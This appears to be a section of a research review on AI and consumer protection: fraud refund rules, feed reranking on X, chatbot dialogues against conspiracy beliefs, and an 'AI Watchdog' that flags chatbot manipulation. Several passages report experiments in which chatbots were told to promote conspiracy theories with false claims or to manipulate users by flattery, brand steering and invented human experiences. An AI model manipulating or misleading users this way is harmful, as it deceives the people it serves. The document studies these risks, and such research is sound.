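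Incentives matter as well as technology. UK Finance reports that 66% of authorised fraud starts online. Platforms can profit from this fraud, as Meta did from scam advertisements. Since October 2024, a British rule has required banks to refund most victims. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that authorised fraud losses on the country's main instant payment system then fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Banks reported strengthening their controls, at a total cost of £44 million to £56 million a year. The estimated fall in losses is the nearest thing to a measure of money saved, but it shows the effect of the rule, not of any AI that banks may have bought because of it.

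UK Finance disputes the result. Frontier counted scams by the date of payment, so it missed frauds that victims had not yet discovered, especially romance and investment scams. UK Finance counts scams when the bank closes the claim, and on that basis authorised losses rose. Its figures also include business and international payments that the rule doesn't cover. Both sides have a stake in the result, because the regulator that made the rule commissioned Frontier's study and UK Finance represents the banks that pay the refunds. The objection is still fair, and a later count of the same payments would show how much the missed frauds change the result.

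Some of the clearest successes against authorised fraud still depend on people. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police if they suspect that a customer is being cheated. In 2025 they made 12,034 emergency calls and prevented losses of £58.8 million, about a tenth of what victims lost to authorised fraud that year. In one case, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came to their branch for another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who had followed the customers there and were waiting outside in a van. An automated payment filter would have had little to go on, because the customers had paid the company before.

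## Can AI help people resist manipulation and overuse?

Besides scams, researchers have tried using AI to protect people from feeds that make them angry, false beliefs they picked up online and chatbots that steer their choices. For overuse, the best evidence is still for self-imposed time limits, which cut social media use by 16% without any AI.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that reordered people's feeds on X during the 2024 American election campaign, without the company's involvement. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their algorithmic feed to a remote server, where a language model identified the political posts and checked them for eight attitudes, including support for undemocratic practices, opposition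 to bipartisan cooperation and hostility towards the other side. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

For the first three days of the ten-day experiment, everyone saw their usual feed. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group, whose feed stayed the same.

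| Compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished (including controls) | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party a day later (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Time spent on X | No significant change | No significant change |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the 2.1-point gain with reversing about three years of growing dislike between American parties. But that dislike built up and lasted, and nobody checked whether the gain lasted beyond the day after the experiment. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with a true effect of anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1 points.

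Meta's 2020 election experiments found no detectable effect on affective polarisation. They changed broad features of the feed, while this experiment targeted a narrow kind of post. That may explain the different result, although the platform and year also differed.

The same tool made people colder towards the other party when the researchers used it to add hostile posts. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so a platform could probably use either version without most users realising. People spent about as long on X as before, so a platform might lose little by adopting the helpful version, but that version wouldn't help someone who wants to scroll less.

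### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Participants first explained what they believed and why, and the model then argued against their particular reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later. This challenged psychologists' long-held doubt that facts could do much to shift such beliefs. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that a professional fact-checker found 99.2% of the model's claims accurate and none false. The conversations did not reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened.

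*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. Belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated subject. Of those who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% ended up leaning against it. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. As in the studies of political persuasion, most of the effect came from information. When the researchers told an earlier model to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9.

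The GPT-5.2 conversations had an effect of 0.88 SD, but this figure makes the effect look larger than it is. Only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher could take part, so their starting beliefs varied less than those of the whole population, and each point of change counts for more on the SD scale. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations about the shootings of Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk and found smaller effects of just under 0.4 SD, possibly because less evidence is available soon after an event.

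People do not seem to change their minds about conspiracy theories just because they defer to a machine. In an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*) found that talking to an AI had similar effects on these beliefs whether participants thought it was an AI or a human expert.

### Talking people into them

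Chatbots that can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories may also be able to increase it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both effects in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale.

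| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards did almost nothing to stop it from promoting a theory. Telling it to use accurate arguments reduced how much it misled people by about two-thirds, while its ability to correct them stayed roughly the same. GPT-5.2 was given no such instruction, but when told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a model that is much better at correcting people than at misleading them, but several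 leading companies had not done so.

The truthful version of GPT-4o still increased belief somewhat, because a chatbot can mislead people with true statements. For example, it could describe a real government cover-up and leave out the evidence against the alleged one under discussion. A tool that checked each claim separately would not detect the omission.

People were poor at telling when a chatbot was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated the chatbot promoting a theory as no more biased than the one debunking it, and they found the promoting chatbot's arguments stronger. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level, but a misled person outside an experiment may never have that second conversation.

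Debunking had some advantages over promotion. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved 7% that far. It also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post on social media, perhaps because people are more careful about what they say publicly than what they privately suspect.

### A watchdog for chatbots

If people can't tell when a chatbot is manipulating them, a second AI might be able to warn them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 Americans who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to manipulate each person ten times by flattering them, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, introducing topics they had not asked about or encouraging something harmful. For instance, it described one hotel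 warmly and at length and the other in a single plain sentence, although the first cost more and had worse ratings.

The watchdog was a separate language model that read every exchange. When it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, and the user saw a message with the name of the suspected tactic and a prompt to think again. The researchers compared two versions of this warning with two kinds of advance briefing and with no help. Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative.

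| Group (30 people each) | Steered recommendations followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warnings that people could dismiss had a statistically significant effect on their behaviour. Half of those without help chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings. Requiring people to write a reply did not make the warnings more effective and may have made them less effective.

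Noticing manipulation and resisting it were largely separate. Four-fifths of participants flagged nothing. The group that resisted best flagged hardly more than the group without help, and did not report more manipulation afterwards. Of the five tactics, people most often flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience, yet they still followed 73% of the recommendations that came with those claims. Flagging is an imperfect measure because people who had just seen a warning may have thought they didn't need to flag the same message.

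The warnings may also have made people more suspicious of the chatbot in general. The researchers' measure covers only recommendations that came with manipulation, so it doesn't show whether people also rejected good advice. This matters because roughly a third of the watchdog's warnings were false alarms in the group with dismissable warnings. For each person in that group, the watchdog caught about 8.7 of the 10 planned manipulations and raised about 4.1 false alarms over the other 18 messages.

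As with scam warnings, the share of false warnings would grow if manipulation were rarer. If one message in 50 were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, the watchdog would correctly flag about 17 out of 1,000 messages and wrongly flag about 220, so 93% of its warnings would be false. People would probably soon learn to ignore them. The experiment was also small, and nobody had to pay for the hotel they chose.

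### Installing a protector and keeping it running

A protective tool helps only the people who install it. On one of the two survey panels that Piccardi and colleagues used, 4,293 people began the screening task and 1,753 installed the extension and opened X. Most of the others dropped out because they were using a phone or an unsupported browser. They had all signed up for paid research, so take-up among ordinary users would probably be lower. Conspiracy believers would be harder to reach, because those in the experiments had joined a paid study without knowing its subject, whereas at home they would have to choose to argue with a chatbot about something they already consider settled.

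Stanford University notes that the feed tool works without X's direct cooperation, and the University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026) reports that the researchers have released its code. But the tool depends on a web page that X controls. X could disable the tool by changing the page, or forbid people to use it.

Platforms may block tools that help people use them less. In 2021 Facebook permanently banned Louis Barclay, a developer whose browser extension emptied a user's news feed by unfollowing all their friends, groups and pages at once. It also threatened legal action, and Barclay withdrew the extension. Ethan Zuckerman, an American academic, later asked a court to declare a similar tool lawful, but a judge dismissed the case in 2024 because Zuckerman had not yet built it.

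Protective AI tools also need access to a lot of private information. The feed extension sent people's feeds to a server, and AI Watchdog has to read every message in a conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. They argue that a watchdog should run on the user's own device, so they chose a model that anyone can download. But the model has 70 billion parameters, too many for most laptops. A private version would need a smaller model, which might make more mistakes.

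A company that ran a watchdog for millions of people could also use the data to list those who are easiest to steer. In the experiment, people who trusted AI more followed more of the steered recommendations and reported less manipulation, though the researchers measured trust only afterwards.

### Relying on the protector

People who get used to an AI protecting them may become worse at protecting themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or AI-generated. In each session, they discussed some items with a chatbot and then judged new ones alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average, but by the fourth week, their accuracy on the items they judged alone was 15.3% lower than at the start.

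This is weaker evidence of lost skill than it sounds, because people's accuracy before talking to the chatbot did not change significantly over the month. They may have become tired or careless after getting help, rather than forgetting how to spot a fake. Each test also had only a few items. The results do suggest that a month of help taught people nothing lasting, even though the help was unusually reliable. The researchers had removed the six of 55 items that the chatbot got wrong. They did not measure whether people wanted the chatbot more or found it hard to do without, so the study doesn't show dependence in the sense used here.

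A further risk is that people may trust a protective AI that is dishonest. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, so trust could increase the harm done by a dishonest protective AI as well as the good done by an honest one. User ratings would be a poor test of honesty, since participants in two of those experiments thought the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories had the better arguments. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to check protective AIs as well as the chatbots they monitor.
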